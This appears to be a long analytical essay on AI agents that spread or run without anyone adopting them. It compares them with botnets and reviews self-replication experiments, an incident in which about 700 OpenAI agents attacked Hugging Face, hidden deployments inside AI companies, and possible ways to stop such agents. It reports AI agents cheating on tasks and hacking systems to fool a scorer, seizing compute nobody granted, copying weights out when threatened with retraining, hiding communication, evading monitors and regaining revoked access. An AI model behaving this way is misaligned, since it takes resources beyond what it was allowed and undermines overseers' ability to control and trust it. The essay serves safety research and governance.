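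Neglected machines are also likely to catch something else. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. (Shared addresses make this figure uncertain, and a day-by-day comparison gives 6%.)

Arrests probably did not end either of the two large botnets, Conficker and Mirai. Police arrested people linked to Conficker in 2011, when it was already declining. In late February 2017, after most of Mirai's decline, they arrested a suspect in an attack on Deutsche Telekom's routers.

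The Emotet malware shows how temporary a police success can be. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries jointly seized its servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year. The operation brought months of relief and may have made the business riskier for everyone in it, though it didn't remove the means or the motive to rebuild.

### Botnets without operators

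A botnet's reproduction number determines whether it can survive without its operators. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen studied about 300 million attempted infections recorded by 7,500 decoy devices and found that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators didn't keep starting new infections.

Under the earlier model of unadopted copies, Mirai's reproduction number must have been well above 1 during its first day and below 1 by the time of this later study. By then, the operators corresponded to the model's leak, so stopping them would eventually have ended the botnet.

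Mozi, a counterexample, also infects household devices, but its machines pass the program and its instructions to one another without a central server. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update meant to shut it down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still reports an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day about two years later, not much below the roughly 17,000 that other researchers had counted in 2022.

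Half of Mozi's infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours. The population could stay level only because each infection led, on average, to about one new one, so the reproduction number was close to 1. A population with a higher number grows until vulnerable machines become scarce, which brings the number down to 1. Machines that recover without a patch can be infected again, so the process can go on indefinitely.

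The supply of vulnerable devices can also grow. In September 2025 the number of addresses infected with Mozi at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old or unsupported devices had come online there, since Mozi hadn't changed.

An adoption requirement can help limit a population of agents like the later Mirai by reducing the number of new starts, but it would do nothing about one like Mozi.

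### The dispute over the analogy

One of Boudry's readers doubted that software could go very feral, since every processor belongs to someone who wants to use it. The reader argued that a feral AI would have to steal a lot of computing power unnoticed, especially to train better versions of itself. Boudry agreed and pointed again to the history of viruses and worms, which haven't come close to bringing down the internet despite having billions of machines to attack. Boudry did accept that some feral AIs might steal processing time without being noticed.

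The five outbreaks support part of this. They did face limits, several of which worked without anyone planning them. Even Conficker was shrinking after six years of neglect.

But they give a weaker guarantee than Boudry suggests, because some of the restraint came from the attackers. Code Red stopped on its author's schedule, while it was still finding new machines. Slammer had no destructive payload, and Moore and colleagues thought its effects would probably have been far more severe with one, or if it had attacked more widely used software. Conficker's owners did little with it before they lost control. These cases show that people could contain the worms that existed, but they are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have done with the same access.

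Others reply to Boudry that malware, unlike an agent, could not plan or adapt. Past cases support this. Code Red spread slowly until someone corrected it. Slammer had programming errors that kept individual copies from reaching parts of the internet, and no copy could notice or repair them. Mozi has kept exploiting the same old weaknesses, the newest from 2022. Whenever malware did adapt, as Conficker and Mirai did, people had rewritten it.

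An agent might do that rewriting itself. Patching one weakness would then be less effective, because the agent could look for others, including ones its author didn't know about at release. It could also spread slowly and quietly, whereas Slammer was easy to notice because it flooded the network.

Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do and to respond faster than a person could. Whether this makes up for more adaptable attackers is an open question that the history of worms can't settle. In past outbreaks, most of the defenders' delay came from getting fixes onto machines, particularly those whose owners didn't know or care that they were vulnerable. A better tool for finding weaknesses doesn't help much when the vulnerable machine is a camera its owner has forgotten.

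### What an agent needs from a machine

The reader's point about processors deserves a separate test, because agents differ greatly in how much computing power they need.

A botnet needs very little from each machine. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. Most of Mirai's devices searched for new victims at less than 250 bytes a second, yet hundreds of thousands of them together could knock large websites offline. It is harder to combine many small contributions to run a large model, because the parts of the model have to exchange data constantly and quickly.

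Kimi K3's weights are about four billion times the size of Slammer. A machine that could hold them is expensive, and whoever pays for it is likely to notice someone else using it. So an agent that carries such weights could infect far fewer machines than Conficker did, and its infections would probably be shorter. It would also spread more slowly, because copying the weights would take about three and a half hours even over a gigabit-per-second connection.

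Scarcity alone doesn't rule out growth, though. Moore and colleagues warned that attackers had previously considered populations of 20,000 machines or fewer too small to target, but that Slammer's speed made them attractive. Smaller models are also easier to copy and run. A 120-billion-parameter model that fits on a single GPU would take about eight minutes to copy over the same connection. As small models improve, more machines will be able to hold a useful one, and the comparison with botnets will fit better.

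If agents with their own weights did find enough machines, Mozi would be the more worrying precedent. There would be no control server to seize and no model provider to cut them off. Somebody would have to find and clean each machine, or its internet provider would have to disconnect it. Arresting whoever released the first copy would help only if the agents needed new releases to survive.

By contrast, the shortage of GPUs does little to limit where agents that call a remote model can go. Their files are about 130 times the size of Slammer, which is still tiny, and an ordinary computer or cheap server can run the rest of the software. In this respect they resemble malware. Boudry's reader was wrong to expect that a feral program must steal a lot of computing power, because it could steal or buy access to a model instead.

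But a computer infected with Conficker kept spreading the worm for years after the worm's operators had gone, while an agent whose model provider stops responding can do nothing until it finds another. The lingering infections are therefore a poor guide to how long such agents would last, though Conficker and Emotet are more useful for understanding how they might recover. Blocking a central service works only while every replacement is also blocked, and an agent that can switch between several companies' models has replacements from the start.

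## AI agents that copy themselves or take computing power

None of those worms and botnets carried a language model. Researchers have since shown that AI agents can copy themselves onto other people's servers when security is weak. There is less evidence that agents would do so unprompted. In the largest incident so far, agents took over another company's servers but apparently didn't copy themselves there.

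### What agents can do

Early tests measured the parts of self-replication separately. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in April 2025, covered obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up on new hardware, and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that scores on its own replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

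An agent that can do each step of a task may still fail to complete the whole task. If it succeeds at each of four steps half the time, it will complete all four in a row only about 6% of the time. In another experiment from early 2025, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters copied itself from start to finish in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to the second machine.

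In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether an AI agent could both break into a server and copy a model onto it. The agent had to install the model and its supporting software, then check that the new copy answered requests. No person helped once a run had started. Some of the results follow.

| Agent | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
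|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rise from 6% to 81% is therefore not a rise in self-replication as defined here. But outside a laboratory, each success would still have added a running copy of Qwen that nobody had agreed to.

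Almost all of that rise came from agents getting better at installing the model. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but only two ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs, and 29 ended with a working copy. Installing software on a server is ordinary technical work that customers want agents to do well, so developers will probably keep improving this ability even if nobody wants agents to replicate.

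Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs, so leaving out refusals makes it look much more dangerous than it was as released. But anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, and the success rate without refusals is more relevant to that risk. The samples are also small. With 48 runs, Qwen3.6-27B's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one run they started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a server in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

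One completed chain doesn't show that chains are reliable. If each step had the model's usual one-in-three success rate, a chain of three would succeed about 4% of the time. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, although the targets differed. Multiplying those rates gives about one complete chain in a thousand attempts.

The targets were also deliberately easy. Each server had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The applications stored the login details for the whole machine where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do. The instructions named the target, which already had the chips the model needed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can copy itself to an undefended machine that somebody has chosen for it. Air and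 colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, but they didn't test that.

(They also didn't train any model for the task or tune the software around it, so the same models might do better with some preparation. And developers have released stronger models since.)

Text can spread between agents without any weights moving. Air and colleagues mention a "worm" that Cohen and colleagues demonstrated in 2024, which was a prompt. When an application built on a language model processed the prompt, it passed the text on to others. Such a worm spreads to agents that are already running, so it creates no new copies of them.

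### What agents do unprompted

Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, but other researchers have put models in situations where copying would help them and recorded what the models did. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when the models controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. In a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

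The highest self-exfiltration rates that Air and colleagues cite are for Claude 3 Opus. After Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, it moved its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

Each of these experiments gave the model a reason to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly added a test in which models face a persistent threat of termination. Such tests help show what might trigger replication, but most agents are never told that somebody is about to delete them. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests up to 2025, even as the models' ability rose.

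A more ordinary reason for agents to take computing power is that it can help them finish a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a case in which testers told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using a particular older model, but the account it was given had run out of credit. Opus noted that only the output would be scored, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that. This wasn't very harmful, but Opus used computing resources that nobody had granted it, and it did so to get a good score rather than to survive.

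Training can strengthen this habit. Developers reward agents for completing difficult tasks, and extra resources sometimes let an agent complete a task it would otherwise have failed. Air and colleagues predict that training on longer tasks will also produce a drive for self-preservation, since an agent can't finish a task after somebody shuts it down. The evidence that agents take resources is much stronger than the evidence that they try to preserve themselves.

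### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they exploit software weaknesses. It meant them to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has confirmed the figure of about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

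Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They quickly found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but worried that the automatic scorer would detect it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they feared, so the attack didn't help them.

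OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe what the agents obtained without permission:

- **At Hugging Face**, they ran their own commands on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took passwords and access keys, a limited amount of internal data, and four private code repositories.
- **At other services**, they used four accounts whose owners had accidentally exposed the login details. OpenAI (2026) says that one account relayed the agents' traffic and another stored their data, while they only read from the remaining two.
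- **At OpenAI itself**, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they could read 956 stored secrets.

The agents used other people's computing power, but there is no sign that any model ran on it. They sent commands to Hugging Face's servers and collected the results, while the models generating the commands kept running at OpenAI. OpenAI's technical account of the intrusion doesn't describe weights leaving the company or a model starting up elsewhere, though it doesn't explicitly rule out either. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach from their investigation.

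The way the attack wound down also suggests that the agents had no copies elsewhere. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues don't know. The runs that ended included every central coordinator of the attack that they had identified, and activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. Copies on outside hardware could have carried on. (The agents had also found little about the scorer by then, which may have reduced their interest.)

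The incident is therefore a serious case of AI agents acquiring resources on their own. As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not copy themselves, since OpenAI had started all of them.

The incident shows a weakness in checks on new accounts. Some agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the investigators that it hadn't seen any succeed. It isn't clear what stopped them. But one agent found 14 working login credentials that users had left exposed, so the group could act through accounts that real people had already opened.

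OpenAI was running the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure their full ability. Afterwards it tested how often, during ExploitGym, models attacked infrastructure they weren't supposed to touch. Using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about OpenAI's own products, but less so about open-weight models, since whoever runs one chooses its instructions.

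Other companies' agents have behaved similarly to OpenAI's. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

In 2024, METR described a threat called "rogue replication", in which AI agents obtain their own resources, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and it employs two of the three investigators.

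Researchers have disagreed about how large such a population could get. Some expect growth to be self-defeating, because a larger population is easier to notice and authorities could make it hard to buy computing power. Others point out that suitable chips are spread around the world and that some sellers do little to check their buyers, so small groups of agents might be very hard to eliminate. These views are compatible, because authorities might be able to keep a population small, with far fewer chips than any legitimate AI company, without ever eliminating it.

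METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, where the agents wouldn't need to find chips. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that such agents could probably have launched a basic "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own without anyone knowing about it, and that they might have had a reason to.

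These deployments would be small. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it was working for could use. For the study, David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was a malicious version of Claude. He found that an agent could probably get enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. If the agent tried to do much with it, he expected the company to catch the agent within days, or at most weeks.

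The agents would have been bad at staying hidden. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The models also made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that drew more attention.

A deployment like this doesn't require self-exfiltration, because the company is already running the model. That matters because companies protect weights better than spare computing time. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and as far as 80,000 Hours knew, Meta had no such rule. An adoption requirement that applied only when a customer bought or installed an agent would miss these copies. To include them, it would also have to cover agents that a developer starts for its own use, including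 those that other agents start on its machines.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that detection can take longer than Rein estimated. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. Alerts followed on 27 June and 5 July, but incident responders didn't understand how much the agents were communicating, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI learned of the breach at Hugging Face a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Rein was studying a different company, so this doesn't refute his estimate, but it shows that a company can see warning signs for weeks without stopping the agents.

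In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) draws on the investigation to make a personal forecast. She thinks that within six months of August 2026, leading agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she expects they could have been much harder to catch if they had focused on fooling people. She also describes how such a deployment might recruit newer models and eventually take control of the company, but this depends on many further steps, and the July investigation provides little evidence about most of them. The forecast about a hidden deployment is easier to support because the agents had already gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

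### Why companies gave replication less weight

AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. Replication used to be prominent in two of them. Anthropic's first framework treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and that the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a category that can delay a model's release to one that the company only researches.

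Air and colleagues record these changes but don't give the companies' reasons. One likely reason is that copying does no harm by itself. An agent that can install itself on a server but can't break into one, deceive anyone or earn money is mostly a nuisance. A company that tests for hacking separately may therefore expect to catch the dangerous models anyway.

Another likely reason is that a release threshold does less good once freely available models have passed it. Open-weight models could already copy themselves in early 2025 if someone gave them access to a second machine. Delaying a new commercial model because it could do the same would not have removed that ability from the world.

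These are reasonable arguments about when to release a model, but agents' ability to replicate still matters for an adoption requirement. Hacking tests wouldn't have detected the improvement in replication between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, because both broke into the easy server nearly every time. A company could publish the results of replication tests without using them in release decisions, so outsiders could see how quickly the ability is improving.

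### From one copy to a lasting population

Air and colleagues' success rates don't show whether copies would have a reproduction number above 1, because the researchers supplied every copy with a suitable target. Outside the laboratory, copies would have to pay for hardware or take it.

Paying for their own computing power seems difficult for AI agents, based on evidence from early 2026. The chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing in any of four runs. The $5,000 could have rented one such chip for three and a half to seven months, but without income the agent could not have paid for a lasting population of copies.

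Four runs of four days are a small sample, and many human businesses earn nothing in their first four days either. Newer models may also do better. $24 to $48 a day is not much to earn, so this obstacle could disappear suddenly if agents learned to do even modestly paid work without supervision.

An agent that takes over hardware avoids paying for computing power, but it needs vulnerable machines with the right chips. The longer each copy lasts, the scarcer those machines would have to be to stop agents from spreading. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 27% of runs, counting refusals as failures. At that rate, a copy would need about four attempts to replace itself. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so four attempts would take two to four hours.

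Defenders are usually slower than that. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, about two days later. A copy that lasted two days and made one attempt an hour would make 48 attempts and, if every target were as easy as Palisade's, leave about 13 successors. Its reproduction number would fall below 1 only if fewer than about one attempt in 13 reached such a target. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a copy lasted ten days, reaching one such target in about 65 attempts would be enough to keep its reproduction number at 1.

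Nobody has published a measurement of how often an agent would find a suitable target, and these figures are based on the assumptions that each attempt is independent and that vulnerable machines don't run out. The figures suggest that a scarcity of easy targets currently protects people more than quick detection does. Air and colleagues say the share of internet-facing servers with suitable chips is still small, but they expect it to grow as companies install more chips and capable models get smaller. The smaller Qwen models may already fit on the most powerful graphics cards sold to consumers.

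An agent's use of stolen computing power may also be easier to notice than the ordinary intrusions behind the ten-day figure, especially since copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes. But a company with suitable chips probably moves large models often, so the transfer may not look unusual. The company could reduce this problem by listing the models it expects to be running and investigating anything else.

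Copies scattered across other people's servers would be harder to remove than OpenAI's agents were, because nobody would have a complete list of them. OpenAI owned the machines its agents ran on and controlled the weights. In the first hours of 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every model in the family behind the attack was shut down, but six days later the company found another version still running.

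Removing every running copy might not be enough to keep agents from regaining access. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents didn't need to be running for this to work. Cleanup therefore also requires dealing with the files agents leave behind and replacing any credentials they may have seen.

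## Who could refuse to run a copy nobody adopted

OpenAI ran both the model and the machines behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A copy running elsewhere usually depends on a company that serves the model, a host that rents out the server, a payment firm, and whoever owns the hardware. An adoption requirement works only if at least one of them can recognise a copy that nobody adopted and is willing to stop it.

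The law rarely requires anyone to refuse to run an unadopted copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. That figure is only a rough guide, because two language models classified the incidents and many of the systems probably had little in common with a spreading agent.

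### What each party can see and refuse

The company serving the model is in the best position to notice copies. An agent like OpenClaw sends its instructions and memory with its requests, so the company could detect the same files arriving from many accounts. But people also copy popular agent files by choice, and the company can't tell from the files whether anyone agreed to a particular copy. It would have to ask the account holder or check a register of agents.

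Much of the technology for this exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what people do with a model after its training, and found that commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen. Ansari warns that these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled at getting around them.

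A refusal takes effect at the agent's next request. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A company can evidently cut off all its customers within hours, but to refuse only unadopted copies it would need to know which of its customers' agents have adopters, and few companies know this.

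Lawsuits give model companies one reason to refuse unadopted copies. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. But a company loses revenue if it refuses an unadopted copy that pays its bills and causes no visible harm.

A host sees less, because it knows how much computing power and traffic a server uses and which services it contacts, but usually not what the software is doing. An agent that calls a remote model uses few resources and looks like any other web application that calls one. Hosts could prepare by watching for servers that call model companies very often, then checking those for other warning signs. A host can switch off a server within minutes of deciding to, but noticing the agent takes longer because, without complaints or unpaid bills, the host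 has little reason to look.

Hosts do act when they are the victims. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, so a company doesn't always have to identify an agent's owner before blocking it. Better tools may also help. In September the chip maker NVIDIA announced a platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave. It does this with separate hardware, which an agent would presumably find harder to disable than a program on its own server, but only hosts that install the platform would benefit.

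Payment firms see who pays whom and how much. They already look for fraud, and could ask for stronger proof of identity when an account seems to be under an agent's control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strict checks at financial services, cloud companies and job sites such as Upwork, where an agent might earn money. A card company can decline the next charge at once, but the copy keeps running until the server time it has already paid for ends, which could take four weeks if it rents by the month.

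Cryptocurrency is harder to block, though it often passes through companies too. *A402* (2026) describes x402, a standard that lets agents pay for online services in digital currency through a central intermediary. In its first seven months, x402 handled more than 100 million payments, worth $24 million in total, through intermediaries including Coinbase, Cloudflare and Google. Any of these companies could refuse an agent's payments. But anyone can create a new digital currency, and agents might move to new ones faster than authorities could act against the old ones.

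Hardware owners can stop a copy by unplugging the machine it runs on, but many wouldn't know it was there. Although a company can monitor its data centre, few people check what their television box is running. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a small model spreading across such devices would have no central point to shut off, although its numbers might take days to double.

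Because so many parties could act, each may leave the job to another. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever possible, with emergency powers to order hosts and similar companies to use it. Such a duty seems necessary here because even a responsible adopter may need help. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, many controls are beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent.

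### Three kinds of agent

How much any refusal achieves depends mainly on where the agent gets its model.

| Kind of agent | Who can withhold the model | What the agent needs after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a closed commercial model | The developer and any company that resells access, at each request | A different model |
| Calls a rented open-weight model | Each company that serves it, but not the developer | Another supplier of the same model |
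| Runs open weights on its own hardware | Nobody | Not applicable, unless it loses the machine |

An agent built on a closed model is the easiest to stop. Only a few companies develop the best closed models, and if they all refused to run the agent, it would have to switch to an open-weight model, which may work less well.

An agent that rents an open-weight model can switch suppliers and keep the same model. Suppose seven companies sell access, as with Kimi K3 in July, and each recognises and refuses nine unadopted agents in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, an agent that tried all seven would have a 52% chance of finding one to serve it. If each company refused 99 in 100, the chance would still be 7%. The companies could catch more of these agents by sharing warnings. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could also refuse an agent on behalf of all its suppliers, although some of them may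 sell access directly too.

An agent running on "its own hardware" is still using a machine that belongs to some person or company. If the agent rents a GPU, the host and the payment firm can still refuse it. If someone has given it a computer at home, only that person can easily stop it, and they presumably want it to run. If it has taken over a stranger's machine, the owner would want to stop it but may not know it is there.

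The number of machines also matters. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, if an AI system has escaped human control but reached only a few data centres, authorities may be able to find them and shut them down quickly. If it has spread across personal computers, stopping it would be much harder, and tracking it down might be "effectively impossible".

### Why open weights are the main exception

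The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it after release. Anyone with the weights, a suitable machine and some freely available software can run the model without any contact with the developer. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from every public site tomorrow, new users would have more trouble finding it, but copies already downloaded would still work. Moonshot wouldn't know everyone who had a copy, because anyone with the weights can pass them on.

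A licence can forbid certain uses, and a court could enforce it against a large company, but an agent that nobody answers for has no reason to comply. Training the model to refuse to copy itself doesn't help much either, since other people can undo that training.

These models are already in ordinary commercial use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs found the models widespread across the American economy but much of their use hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

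According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and hasn't paid one, so Alibaba has no account to close. But the models run on the servers of a US-based provider, which could stop them. Airbnb's assistant therefore belongs with the rented agents rather than those on their own hardware.

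The report calls its three companies illustrative, so they don't show what share of businesses use these models. It also argues that Congress should support American competitors, and stressing the danger helps that case. Its point about tracking is still convincing. It compares the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. A renamed model inside another company's product is much harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mast.

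Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. In testimony to Congress in April, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The estimate compares Chinese and American models rather than open and closed ones, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to a US government commission quoted in The News, Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap.

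The gap may be shorter for hacking. The House report says that in September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report adds that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

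Open-weight models lag closed models by five to seven months, which limits how long closed-model companies can hold back agents by refusing to serve them. If a closed model became good enough in January to support an agent that could sustain itself, an open-weight model might reach the same level by the summer. Hosts and payment firms could use those months to prepare, because the closed-model companies' refusals would matter much less afterwards.

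The report's recommendations would help hardware owners know what they are running, but might make the problem of recalling models worse. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they include an "AI bill of materials," a record of the models in a product. The chairs also want the United States to build its own open-weight models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them. American models would reduce Chinese influence, which is the chairs' main worry, but an American developer can't withdraw downloaded weights either.

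### Automaton

Some people want agents that run without anyone's continuing permission. On 17 February 2026, according to CryptoRank, the entrepreneur Sigil Wen announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description, says each agent should earn money to pay for its computing power, and that "if it cannot pay, it stops existing". A successful agent is supposed to start another, give it money and write its first instructions.

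A person starts the first agent and so is its adopter, but any successors the agent starts by itself are unadopted. The project's rules do forbid agents to harm or deceive people, even to avoid running out of money, and the creator has the right to audit every change an agent makes to itself. Publishing these rules doesn't show that the agents follow them.

Conway also runs a cloud service for the agents. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports that it requires no account or identity check and takes payment in stablecoins. Copies therefore skip one of the usual checks that could stop them, but Conway itself could switch off the servers. In February the service offered closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which those companies could withdraw. It also offered Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Conway could keep serving without its developer's agreement.

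Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Wen: "Bro, this is wrong." EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI, since an agent that people rarely check can pursue the wrong aims for longer. He also doubted that the agents were as independent as Wen claimed, because they rely on centralised models and hosts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly argues that a digital wallet doesn't free an agent from human control, because operators can still shut down its model or servers.

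COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* criticised the project for a different reason, the risk that people gradually lose influence as AI systems take over more of what they do. The developer Nader Dabit defended it, saying that people in cryptocurrency had always made progress by building strange things before anyone understood their value. Bankless favours more experiments of this kind in controlled settings, which would keep most of what Dabit values while still letting someone end the experiment.

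No verified result shows an Automaton agent supporting itself and a line of successors. BestHub's *Automaton* claims that more than 18,000 agents registered within days, but Moltbook showed that registrations can mean little. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post written in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, reports that the agent had about $7.61 in credits after more than 230 hours on Conway's service. That balance doesn't show how much the agent earned and how much a person gave it.

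Fuller figures are available for a similar agent outside the project, though nobody has verified those either. According to its blog, samiopenlife, the agent spent $2,370 over 79 days and earned $50. At its budget of $30 a day, those earnings would have paid for about 40 hours of operation. If that is typical, whoever funds such an agent can shut it down by stopping payment. That person is the adopter in practice, whatever the project's publicity says about independence.

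### Power over legitimate agents

If model companies, hosts and payment firms had to refuse unadopted copies, a few large businesses would decide which agents could run. They might shut out agents belonging to a competitor or a political group they disliked, and claim they did it for safety. Anthropic's decision to stop customers from using Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw shows how much one company's policy can affect agents that people have knowingly adopted. United Airlines plans to go further and block customers from using AI agents at all, citing cyber threats, according to a news brief published alongside Smalley's article.

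Governments could use the same powers. In June, all of Fable 5's users lost access because the government wanted to exclude some of them, and worldwide access didn't return until 1 July. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

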